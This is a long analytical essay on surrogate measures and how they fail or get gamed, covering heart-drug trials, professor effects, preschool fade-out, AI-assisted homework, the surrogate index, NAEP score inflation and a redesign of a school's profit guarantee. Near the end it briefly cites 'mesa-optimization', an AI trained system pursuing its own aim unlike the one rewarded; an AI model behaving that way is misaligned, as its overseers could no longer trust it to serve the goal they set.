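The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. People who have many irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats because they expected the drugs to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The researchers first gave patients a drug and admitted to the main comparison only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone they compared. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo. In 1991, Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

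Most of the extra deaths came from heart-rhythm problems, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The original correlation was real, but the extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs didn't repair that damage, and they sometimes set off more dangerous rhythms.

Other surrogates in medicine have been reliable. Doctors have run trials that counted strokes, and found that several kinds of drug that lower blood pressure generally prevent strokes too.

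### Professors whose students do well now

Similar tests are rare in education, because students usually choose their courses and teachers. One is possible at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses and requires everyone to take the more advanced courses that follow. Even a humanities student with a bad calculus professor must go on to Calculus II and several engineering courses.

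Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records on 10,534 students to estimate how much each calculus professor raised their students' scores in calculus and in later courses. All calculus students took the same exams, and the professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own class's scores.

Professors who ranked high on their students' calculus scores tended to rank low on their students' performance in later courses, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two rankings. The professor who contributed least to students' later performance ranked seventh best on calculus scores and sixth best on student evaluations. Compared with lecturers, senior professors were about 0.7 standard deviations lower on the calculus measure and about 0.7 higher on the later-course measure.

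Carrell and West could only guess at the reason. Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have raised scores by coaching students for it, while senior professors may have spent more time on ideas that mattered later.

The figure of −0.68 probably overstates the conflict. It compares estimates for individual professors, while the variances and covariance in the underlying model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance isn't statistically significant. The effects were also small. A markedly better calculus professor raised scores by about 0.6% of the available points. The study doesn't establish that professors who raise calculus scores harm their students, but it gives no support for using those scores to predict which professors' students will do well later.

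### Effects that fade, and sometimes return

Preschool often raises children's test scores at first, but their advantage over other children then shrinks. Researchers call this *fade-out*. It could mean that preschool had no lasting effect, or that the tests stopped measuring what it had changed.

Boston's public preschools had more applicants than places, and the city broke ties at random. *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston* (Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters, 2023) followed more than 4,000 children who applied at age four between 1997 and 2003. Preschool had no detectable effect on their state test scores in grades 3 to 10. Yet it raised the share who went to college on time by 8.3 percentage points, from 46%, and the share who finished high school by 6 points.

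Studies of later cohorts in the same programme found gains during preschool that had disappeared by elementary school. Anyone judging the programme by third-grade scores would probably have called it a failure.

A broader set of measures at age 12 might not have predicted later results much better. Gray-Lobe and colleagues found no effect of preschool on behaviour in middle school, but in high school the children who had attended preschool had fewer suspensions and were less likely to spend time in juvenile detention. This improvement may help explain the rise in college attendance, but it appeared only a few years before the students reached college age.

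Tennessee's state preschool programme is a good reason to take fade-out seriously. In *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022) followed 2,990 children from low-income families, some of whom had been randomly offered a place. According to The Hechinger Report, the early gains had gone by the end of kindergarten, and by the end of third grade the effect was slightly negative. By sixth grade the children with offers were further behind on state tests and had more disciplinary problems and worse attendance.

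Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that about a third of the comparison children had gone to other preschools, such as the federal Head Start programme. This could explain why the state programme showed little benefit, but it could explain harm only if the other preschools were better than the state's.

Sixth grade is a long way from adulthood, so the Tennessee children might yet catch up, as the Boston results suggest. But discipline improved in Boston and got worse in Tennessee, which makes a similar recovery harder to count on. Both programmes produced early gains, and an official couldn't have predicted from those gains alone which would do better.

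Project STAR, an older Tennessee experiment, further complicates the choice of horizon. In the 1980s it randomly assigned 11,571 children and their teachers to classrooms in the first years of school. Raj Chetty and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, linked those children to their adult tax records. Children in better classrooms, as judged by their classmates' scores at the end of the year, did better on tests at the time. Their advantage in test scores faded in later grades, but gains in qualities such as effort and initiative lasted. At 27 these children were earning more, and more of them had gone to college.

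Gray-Lobe and colleagues take this as evidence that immediate gains in test scores may predict long-term effects better than later scores do. If that's right, moving the horizon from age 6 to age 14 would have made the measurement worse, even though 14 is closer to adult life. A later deadline gives more of the benefits time to appear, but the measure may still not capture them.

### Homework that no longer predicts the exam

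Teachers use homework marks as a surrogate for exam results, because they expect students who do well on homework to do well in the exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that holds when students have AI. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised math with an ordinary chatbot, with a version designed to protect learning, or with no AI. They then all took an exam without AI. The table compares each AI group with the students who had none. Its lower right-hand figure comes from Knowledge at Wharton.

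| Help during practice | Practice grades | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Protective version | +127% | about the same |

Practice grades rose in both groups without any rise in exam grades. The group with the larger practice gain also avoided the harm that the other group suffered, so no single conversion factor could have been used to predict exam grades from practice grades.

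*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county over 30 months. It compared students before and after they started using AI tools of their own choosing with students who never used AI. Within about six months, the AI users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

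The harm to entrance exam scores took longer to appear, presumably because those exams cover several years of work. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 18% lower on the college entrance exam and 24% lower on the high school entrance exam. The average loss across all users was only about 7%, because many had started recently. A study that stopped after a few months would have missed most of the harm.

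Higher homework scores went with higher exam scores among students who didn't use AI, but with lower exam scores among AI users whose homework scores were above average. A teacher who had learned over many years to trust very good homework scores would now misjudge which students were likely to do badly on the exam.

The reason seems to be that most users let AI do their homework. About four-fifths of those who had used it for more than five months finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. That comparison isn't proof, since the students who kept working may have differed in other ways. Strömberg and colleagues also point to a trial at Harvard in which physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor.

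The size of the loss deserves some caution. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* notes that a fall of 1.4 standard deviations is extraordinarily large for education research. Students chose when to start using AI and reported the dates themselves. Some may have started after a shock that would have hurt their grades anyway, such as a parent leaving to work elsewhere. But a fall this large was extremely rare among non-users, so such shocks probably explain only a small part of the loss.

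### Combining several early results

One early result often misses part of what a programme does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine several. Their method needs an experiment whose early results are in but whose later ones aren't, and older records of other people that include both. The older records don't have to show who took part in any programme.

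1. Use the older records to predict the later result from the early results and each person's background. This prediction is the *surrogate index*, E[Y | S, X].
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the participants' average. The difference is the forecast of the programme's long-term effect.

Suppose a tutoring programme raises math scores by 0.2 standard deviations but lowers reading scores by 0.1. In the older records, an extra standard deviation in math goes with $3,000 more in yearly earnings at 30, and one in reading goes with $2,000 more. The forecast is then

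0.2 × $3,000 − 0.1 × $2,000 = $400

a year. Without the index, an official would have to guess how much the loss in reading matters.

The forecast is right if three assumptions hold. The experiment must compare similar people, which random assignment ensures. The early results must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. And people with the same background and early results must have the same later results, on average, in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption *comparability*, and they think earlier researchers relied on it without stating it.

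Adding more early results makes Prentice's criterion easier to satisfy. If a programme improves math, language and social skills, and all three affect earnings, an index based only on math will leave out part of the programme's effect on earnings.

But the extra measures only help if researchers can tell from the older records how much weight to give each one. Suppose the coaching example also had a second test that coaching can't affect, so its score always equals skill. The older records cover only uncoached students, who score the same on both tests, so researchers can't use them to tell which test to trust. Averaging the two would forecast a benefit of half a point, when coaching actually does 1 point of harm. Researchers would need records that included some coached students.

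### A test with nine years of job records

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside County randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Riverside encouraged people to take any job they could find. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years, and most of the benefit came early.

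Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to forecast them. Their older records came from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored who had been in the programme there. The table compares their forecast with a simpler method, which assumes the average effect so far will continue. All figures are percentage points of employment.

| Quarters of early results | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
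|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was very close to the true 6.4 points, while the simpler method's was nearly twice as high. The index did better because it gave early jobs only moderate weight in predicting later work, since people in the other counties often lost or left theirs. It also forecast earnings well, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

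With only one quarter of results, the index was much worse than the simpler method. The test was also somewhat easier than it looks, because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of its 6.4 points.

Because the later results existed, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. Prentice's criterion passed with six quarters of early results, but comparability failed. Over the nine years, the employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among similar people elsewhere with the same early results. The forecast was probably still accurate because a gap that affects participants and the control group equally disappears when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

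If Prentice's criterion might be false, six quarters of data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so the early results alone don't show whether the programme helped or hurt. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have correctly forecast the effects of many programmes. The result from one county is promising, but predicting later employment from early employment is a much smaller extrapolation than predicting a career from a teenager's profit.

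The Riverside index compared participants with people left out at random, while the federal job-training measures had no control group, so the index's success doesn't conflict with their poor record. Even with a perfect surrogate, Founders School couldn't work out its effect from its own students' profits alone, because it would also need a control group.

Companies face the same problem when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* calls the simplest solution an "autosurrogate", which uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, to predict the long-run effect. For Riverside after six quarters, the right factor would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have known that without later results from somewhere.

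An index can be useful for decisions as well as forecasts. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested one for choosing which customers should receive an offer. After the first month, its estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue were indistinguishable from the real ones. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. But 18 months is short compared with the time between school and middle age.

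### Hidden causes

Prentice's criterion can fail even when a programme works entirely through the early result. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) traces this to hidden factors that affect both the early result and the later one.

Drive may raise both a teenage founder's profit and their later earnings. Suppose that, in the older records, each extra $100,000 of profit at 18 goes with $10,000 more in yearly earnings at 30, and that $4,000 of this comes from the profit itself, which gives a founder savings and a reputation. The other $6,000 appears because driven teenagers make more profit and would have earned more anyway. If a school raises a student's profit by $100,000 without making the student more driven, the index predicts a gain of $10,000 a year, but earnings rise by only $4,000.

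A programme can improve an early result that usually goes with a better later one, and still make the later one worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, and the heart drugs are an example.

More records won't correct the error if they also lack a measure of drive. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes using other measured variables as stand-ins for the unmeasured factor. For drive, those might include whether a teenager kept up a difficult hobby for years. This replaces one assumption with others that may be easier to defend.

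### When a good link stops working

Suppose researchers overcame all of this and found a reliable link between profit at 18 and earnings at 30. Anyone who is 30 in 2026 turned 18 in 2014. The first Founders School class should graduate in 2030 and reach 30 around 2042. Anyone using the link to forecast that class's earnings would have to assume that profit in 2030 leads to the same earnings 12 years later as profit in 2014 did.

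There are good reasons to doubt that the link between early and later results will hold over time. A teenager who made $100,000 from an app in 2014 had probably learned to program, and employers paid well for programmers. In 2030 a student might make the same amount from an app that AI wrote, or might learn to program and find that employers no longer pay for it. Either change would break comparability, and the later results that could reveal it wouldn't arrive for years. The choice of age 30 matters too, because a career that is ahead at 30 can fall behind later, as happens between general and vocational careers in some countries.

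Early results can also stop predicting later ones when people start using them as targets. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisements. When adverts are informative, people who click on them are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. But an advertiser who wants more clicks can write clickbait, which attracts clicks from people who have no intention of buying. Including the time people spend on the website makes the forecast harder to manipulate. Similarly, using several school tests makes it harder to gain by teaching to one of them.

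But an index also puts a published price on each early result. In the tutoring example, if a school were paid the predicted earnings, it would get $1,500 a year for raising a student's math score by half a standard deviation, whether the student understood more math or had memorised last year's questions. The index was accurate for students whose schools had no reason to drill them on old questions.

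The Riverside index could fail in the same way. If California had paid job centres according to their clients' first six quarters of employment, a centre could have subsidised temporary jobs that ended in the seventh. Courty and Marschke found evidence that a measure's correlation with the true goal fell once rewards depended on it, which suggests that this worry is realistic. So a surrogate that passes its tests when little is at stake should be tested again once people can gain from it.

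### What would validate profit at 18

Founders School could start by holding a lottery among applicants it would be willing to admit. It would record everyone's background, then follow both the winners and the losers. It would calculate their profits at 18 by the same rules, then ask them at 25, 30 and 40 about their earnings and the other things it hopes to improve.

Researchers could then compare winners and losers who had made similar profits. If winners who made $300,000 by 18 earned $70,000 at 30, while similar losers with the same profit earned $85,000, some of the winners' profit probably came from help that didn't last. If the winners earned more, the school had taught them something that profit didn't capture. Profit would meet Prentice's criterion only if the two groups later earned about the same.

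This comparison would be hardest at $1 million, where the guarantee applies. Few losers would make that much without the school, so there might be nobody to compare the successful winners with.

The school would also need far more students. Suppose yearly earnings at 30 have a standard deviation of $50,000, and the school raises them by $10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about

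2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50,000 / 10,000)² = 392

people in each group. With 20 students in a class, the school would take 20 years to admit that many. If it grew to 1,000 students, it would need about two. Founders' earnings vary more than most people's, so the real number would probably be higher.

Even then, one school would provide only one estimate of the effect on profit and one of the effect on later earnings. To learn whether raising profit generally leads to better careers, researchers would need lotteries at perhaps 20 programmes, so they could check whether those that raised early profit the most also raised later earnings the most. At least some of the programmes should have a guarantee or a similar reward, because the link might hold only where nobody is under pressure to raise profit.

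Researchers could do one part of this work now, using tax records. Americans generally have to file a return if they make $400 or more from self-employment, even as teenagers. The usual form for a small business lists gross profit and advertising separately, so researchers with access to the records could approximate the school's own measure and then see how people who had run businesses at 18 were doing at 30 or 40. The records would miss businesses that teenagers ran through companies or in their parents' names. Also, most of the teenagers in the records would have attended schools that had no stake in their profits.

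## Designing measures that stay closer to the goal

Without waiting for such evidence, Founders School could change what it measures, how much money depends on the result, and who does the measuring. Each change has a drawback, and some move the problem elsewhere.

### Several measures at once

Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up 50% of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for 0%. Even a crude measure of a neglected subject, such as hours spent in art classes, gives the school some reason not to cut that subject.

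In the earlier example of the five-hour afternoon, counting study at half the weight of sales would cut the loss to the goal from 29% to 5%. This assumes that somebody can measure study about as well as sales.

American college rankings are a discouraging precedent. *U.S. News & World Report* combines many measures, and the share of reachable alumni who donated used to make up 5% of the total. Even that weight was enough to lead Albion College in Michigan to inflate its figure. Weisbrod describes how the college asked graduating students for $30 each and recorded the gift as $6 a year for five years, so that one donation counted five times.

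Weisbrod accepts that more measures create more opportunities of this kind. He still prefers many measures to one if the rewards are weak, because he thinks tying money to a single number does more damage.

If a school adds its measures into a single score, extra profit can make up for bad writing. Setting a separate minimum for each measure prevents this, but then a capable student can fail by bad luck. A student with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests has only a 66% chance of passing all four.

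A more basic objection is that using many measures blurs responsibility. Manheim warns that when a score has many parts, people may not know what to aim at, and designers have more trouble foreseeing how people will exploit it. A guide whose student has sold nothing could point to the student's essays. Parents can easily check whether a school met a single target, but they may not be able to tell whether a drop in one part of an index matters.

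Manheim also suggests choosing the weights after the work is finished, or setting them at random, so that nobody knows in advance which part of the measure to target. Families with $600,000 at stake would reasonably object to learning the rules at the end, but they might accept a random choice between two tests that the school had described in advance.

### Weaker rewards

Weisbrod thinks strong rewards suit work that people can measure accurately and where they are likely to catch cheats. Weak rewards are a better fit for work that is complex, expensive to measure and easy to fake, like most teaching.

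The size of a reward matters mainly relative to the other rewards on offer. Weisbrod cites a study of football coaches' contracts in the Big Ten, a university sports league, in which the largest bonus for players' grades was less than 10% of the largest bonus for winning games.

Whether a reward comes all at once or grows gradually also matters. After the Second World War, the US government let colleges keep a veteran's full tuition for a course if he stayed until a set date. At least one school gave veterans in its television-repair course a free television for staying that long. After that date, the school had no financial reason to care whether they learned anything. If the payment had grown with each week of attendance, no single date would have mattered enough to justify giving away a television, though the school would still have been paid for attendance rather than learning.

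People may not try as hard when rewards are weaker. An Education Next article on school accountability describes a study by Martin Carnoy and Susanna Loeb, who found that math scores grew faster between 1996 and 2000 in states with stronger accountability systems. They used a national test that didn't determine the schools' rewards, so the gains didn't come only from practicing for the rewarded test. But *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* looked at the years after the No Child Left Behind law and found inconsistent results across grades and subjects. States that choose strict systems may also differ in other ways, so neither comparison establishes how much less effort people would make if rewards were weaker.

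Another way to reduce the pressure is to reward people for reaching a standard but not for exceeding it. The guarantee already does this, since the school keeps no extra tuition when a student makes $2 million. But a limit can backfire. Manheim gives the example of regulators capping the hours that airline crews could work. Airlines then scheduled crews as close to the cap as they could, and crews may have ended up working more than before.

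### Payment after a delay

If a school received part of its tuition only when its graduates did well at 25, it would have a reason to teach things that benefit students after 18, but it would need enough money to operate until that tuition arrived.

MissionU opened in 2017 with a one-year programme in data analytics and a first class of 25. It charged nothing upfront, and graduates who earned at least $50,000 were to pay 15% of their income for three years. According to Weisbrod, applications fell sharply in the second year and the school closed in 2018, long before it could have collected most of those payments. Its immediate problem seems to have been a shortage of applicants, so its closure is weak evidence against delayed payment.

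Founders School has a billionaire backer and could afford to wait, but a delay weakens the reward. At 5% interest, $100,000 that arrives seven years late is worth about $71,000 today. Manheim notes that even end-of-year bonuses may motivate people less than immediate ones, and that slow feedback makes it harder to learn what works. Lambda School sold its claims to such money, so Founders School would also have to promise not to sell its own.

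### A check that nobody is paid to pass

A school can keep a measure that carries rewards and add a second one that carries none. The best-known example is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American test of reading, math and other subjects. Typically, about 1,750 students in each state take it for a given grade and subject. Each student answers only some of the questions, and no student or school receives a score, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. States' own tests, by contrast, cover nearly all students, and schools can face penalties for poor results.

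If students have learned more math, their scores should rise on both high-stakes and low-stakes tests. When scores rise faster on the high-stakes test, researchers call it *score inflation*. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found a considerable amount of it in several states.

The most famous case is Texas, where fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*). On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for others. The state test suggested that black and Hispanic students were quickly catching up with white students, but on NAEP the groups gained almost equally.

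RAND, a research organisation, published the paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Another RAND team had recently praised the state's NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the two studies as seemingly contradictory. They are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because Klein and colleagues also found a large NAEP gain in fourth-grade math, well above the national one. Texas students were probably learning more than before, but the improvement was much smaller than the state's own scores implied. This fits the later finding that pressure on the weakest Texas high schools slightly raised some students' adult earnings.

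Scores can rise more on one test than on another without being inflated. If a state teaches more fractions and tests them heavily, its students may improve at fractions without gaining much on a broader exam. Jacob found that differences in the skills tested and the question formats explained the gap between tests for Texas fourth graders, but not for eighth graders.

The pattern continued after No Child Left Behind became law in 2002. Fuller, Wright and colleagues (2007) found that fourth graders' earlier progress largely faded, though math scores kept rising more slowly, while results in many states seemed to keep climbing. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024. They found that state scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years, down from 0.08 in two earlier studies. They say this could reflect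 score inflation, or state tests that match local teaching better.

Their figures for 2015 to 2024, leaving out the pandemic years, give a rule for converting one test into the other:

expected NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.26 × (state test change − 0.029)

The two constants are the average two-year changes, so state scores typically rose slightly while NAEP scores fell. If a state's own scores rose by 0.13, its expected NAEP gain would be only about 0.01.

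NAEP samples are small, and less than half of the variation in its two-year changes reflects real differences between states. The typical error in estimating a state's true change on NAEP was 0.047 using NAEP alone, 0.087 using raw state scores, and 0.027 using both with suitable weights. So even an inflated measure can be worth keeping when there is a second one to correct it.

*Mesa-Optimization is Destroying Education* (Duffy, 2026) describes what can happen when a check is removed. The University of California stopped using the SAT and ACT in admissions. A 2025 report at its San Diego campus found that about one in eight new students tested below high school level in math. Those in the lowest remedial course had averaged an A-minus in high school math, so their grades had not revealed the problem. The pandemic had also disrupted the students' schooling, so dropping the tests was probably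 not the only cause.

For Founders School, the check could be an unfamiliar business problem that outsiders set and mark. With 12 students in a class, though, average scores would have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations between one class and the next before anyone could be confident that the difference wasn't chance. The school would also have to avoid advertising good results, because parents would then expect them and staff would start preparing students for the problem. Duffy has a similar worry about Alpha, whose students do extremely well on MAP, a national test of academic progress, and thinks relying on that test alone would be risky.

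### Applicants who didn't get in

A check like this still measures an outcome. To estimate its impact, the school would have to follow similar teenagers who went elsewhere.

The school already collects much of the information needed to compare admitted students with rejected applicants. Every applicant who finishes the two-week selling challenge submits a video, a write-up and links to what they made, and the school also has applicants' aptitude scores. An outsider could pair each admitted student with the most similar rejected applicant, then follow both. The outsider should choose the pairs before anyone knows the outcomes and exclude applicants who vanished during the challenge, since they were probably less determined.

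A lottery would be more reliable, because some of the school's reasons for choosing applicants are presumably missing from the records. But Eliason told The OSVerse that the school was too selective to fill all its places, so he evidently didn't think he had enough equally good applicants to hold a lottery.

The school would probably have to pay the other families to share their accounts. Some of their children would attend schools such as Horace Mann and Exeter, which Eliason sees as competitors. The comparison would then show how Founders School differs from another expensive school, which is probably what most parents who apply want to know.

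The main problem is again the small number of students. Suppose the true success rates are 30% for admitted students and 5% for the others. With 12 students in each group, the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 29 points either way. After five classes of that size, it is about 13 points. If refunds depended on this comparison in the first few years, they would be largely a matter of chance.

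### When everyone says yes

Alpha's old survey question, "Do you love school?", had a different problem, since as many as 98% of students said yes. Only 54% say yes to its replacement, which asks whether they like school more than vacation.

The information in a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share who say yes. At 98% this is 0.14 bits, and at 54% it is almost 1, the maximum. The new question is therefore about seven times as informative about how students differ.

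The new question isn't necessarily a better measure of whether children love school. A child might prefer school because their friends are there, or because their parents work all summer. Changing the question also means nobody can compare this year's 54% with last year's 98%. Alpha could have asked both questions for a year, and could still ask the old one occasionally, because a fall from 98% to 80% would be worth knowing about.

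Organisations also retire measures for worse reasons. After criticism over how few players graduated, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs American college sport, adopted a new graduation rate that leaves out students who transfer. There is an argument for leaving them out, since a player may graduate somewhere else, but the new measure also solved the NCAA's publicity problem. Weisbrod reports that the rate for men's basketball at the University of Florida was 67% by the federal government's method and 100% by the NCAA's. For football, the figures were 35% and 72%.

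Alpha instead switched to a question that fewer students answer yes to. That makes the change more credible, although Eliason calls the 54% "an insane metric" and clearly regards it as good publicity. If he keeps quoting it, guides will have a reason to care how students answer, and Alpha may eventually have to replace that question too.

### Judges and goals can drift too

One alternative to numerical measures is to ask sensible people for their judgement. In Manheim's example, programmers who rate one another's work can penalise code written quickly but badly, which a count of finished tasks would reward. But people can flatter their judges or pretend to be busy, and colleagues who compete for the same bonus may mark each other down. Grades are also human judgements, and Weisbrod notes that the share of A grades at Harvard rose from 60% in 2011 to 79% in 2021. Some of that rise may reflect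 better students, but professors also have good reasons to avoid arguments about marks.

Duffy has a deeper objection to all of these remedies. He borrows the term *mesa-optimization* from AI research, where it describes a trained system that pursues an aim of its own, which may differ from the one its training rewarded. He thinks something similar happens in schools. People decide together what education is for, so "every pressure that corrupts a metric can also corrupt the objective behind it". By the late 1980s, he writes, university administrators had begun to talk about success rates as though these were the purpose of a university. A better measure wouldn't have helped much, because the people choosing it no longer wanted the original goal.

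This could happen at Founders School. Eliason now says it would be a failure if students came out obsessed with money. If the school grows to 1,000 students because of its guarantee, it may hire people who like the guarantee and attract parents who want the million dollars. Ten years later, without anyone having falsified anything, "students who can make a million dollars" might seem an adequate description of what the school is for.

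"Every pressure" seems too strong. Doctors who have to meet a target for waiting times can still want their patients to recover. Duffy's solution also relies on measurement. AI systems would test students continuously, with published difficulty settings so that outsiders could see when a district had chosen easy ones. That might well expose inflated grades, but it couldn't settle what the tests should cover. The school could at least write down its goals now, before it has results to defend, and ask outsiders to compare its decisions with those goals every few years. Manheim similarly advises people to agree on the goal before they choose a measure, and to measure nothing if they can't find a measure that would do more good than harm.

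### A redesigned guarantee

The school could combine several of these ideas. As an illustration with invented amounts, suppose tuition stays at $600,000 and $400,000 of it is refundable in three parts.

- **Profit at 18: $200,000.** The family gets back 20 cents for every dollar by which the student falls short of $1 million in gross profit. An outside accountant removes sales to relatives.
- **Understanding at 18: $100,000.** Four founders with no connection to the school read the student's record of business decisions, with the profits hidden, and then question the student. Each one who concludes that the student doesn't understand the business triggers a refund of $25,000.
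- **Work or study at 25: $100,000.** A bank holds this money. The family gets it back if the graduate spent most of the previous two years neither studying nor earning a living from people outside the family, with exceptions for illness and caring for children.

The school would also collect some results with no money attached, including the unfamiliar business problem, an essay written without AI, the comparison with applicants who didn't get in, and graduates' opinion of the school at age 25. No money should depend on that opinion, because a graduate whose family could recover $100,000 by calling the school a waste of time would have a reason to say so.

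Manheim recommends trying to cheat a measure before adopting it. The right-hand column of the table lists the most likely results of trying this with the measures here.

| Change | What it removes or reduces | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding refund | Late gambles and the cliff at $1 million | A small gain from hiding sales for every family below $1 million |
| Less money on profit | Pressure to cut study and avoid risky ideas | Less reason for the school to try hard |
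| Outside judges | Success through contacts or AI without understanding | Rehearsed answers and lenient judges |
| Money held until 25 | Neglect of anything that pays off after 18 | More reason to admit students who would do well anyway |
| Unpaid checks | Credit for good selection that looks like good teaching | Expense, and a temptation to advertise the best results |

The sliding refund makes the largest difference near the deadline. For the student stuck at $700,000, a late gamble with a 20% chance of success is worth $120,000 to the school under the present guarantee. Under the sliding refund, the school keeps $140,000 of the profit portion if the student does nothing. If it encourages the gamble, and failure would leave the student with $100,000, it can expect to keep only $56,000.

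It helps less when a student is choosing between the safe online shop and the bold new product. Both earn nothing if they fail, so the slope doesn't change which one is better for the school. The school still gains $90,000 when the student picks the shop, down from $270,000 because less money depends on profit.

The next table compares refunds for four students.

| Student | Present refund | New refund at 18 | New refund at 25 |
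|---|---|---|---|
| $950,000, growing firm, understands it | $600,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| $1.05 million from a dead fad, can't explain it, idle at 25 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 from dental software, about to take off | $600,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| No profit, understands why, later goes to college | $600,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The first two rows now come out in the order most people would choose. The last row is harder to defend to parents. That student may have had a good education, but the family paid for a school that promised $1 million and would get back a third of its money instead of all of it.

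The test at 25 has a low bar, and most children of families who can pay $150,000 a year would clear it wherever they went to school. A higher bar, such as a salary of $100,000, would distinguish better between graduates but would penalise the school for a student still in medical school or in the third year of building something difficult. The low bar mainly protects against the worst outcomes, so $100,000 may be too much to attach to it.

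The new contract would be longer, more open to dispute and much harder to summarize, and it would lose some of the discipline that comes from a promise nobody can argue with. The school could limit that loss by publishing every result, including the unpaid ones, and by setting a date to review the measures after the first class graduates. If all four judges approve nearly every student for several years, the school should do what Alpha did with its survey and ask a harder question.
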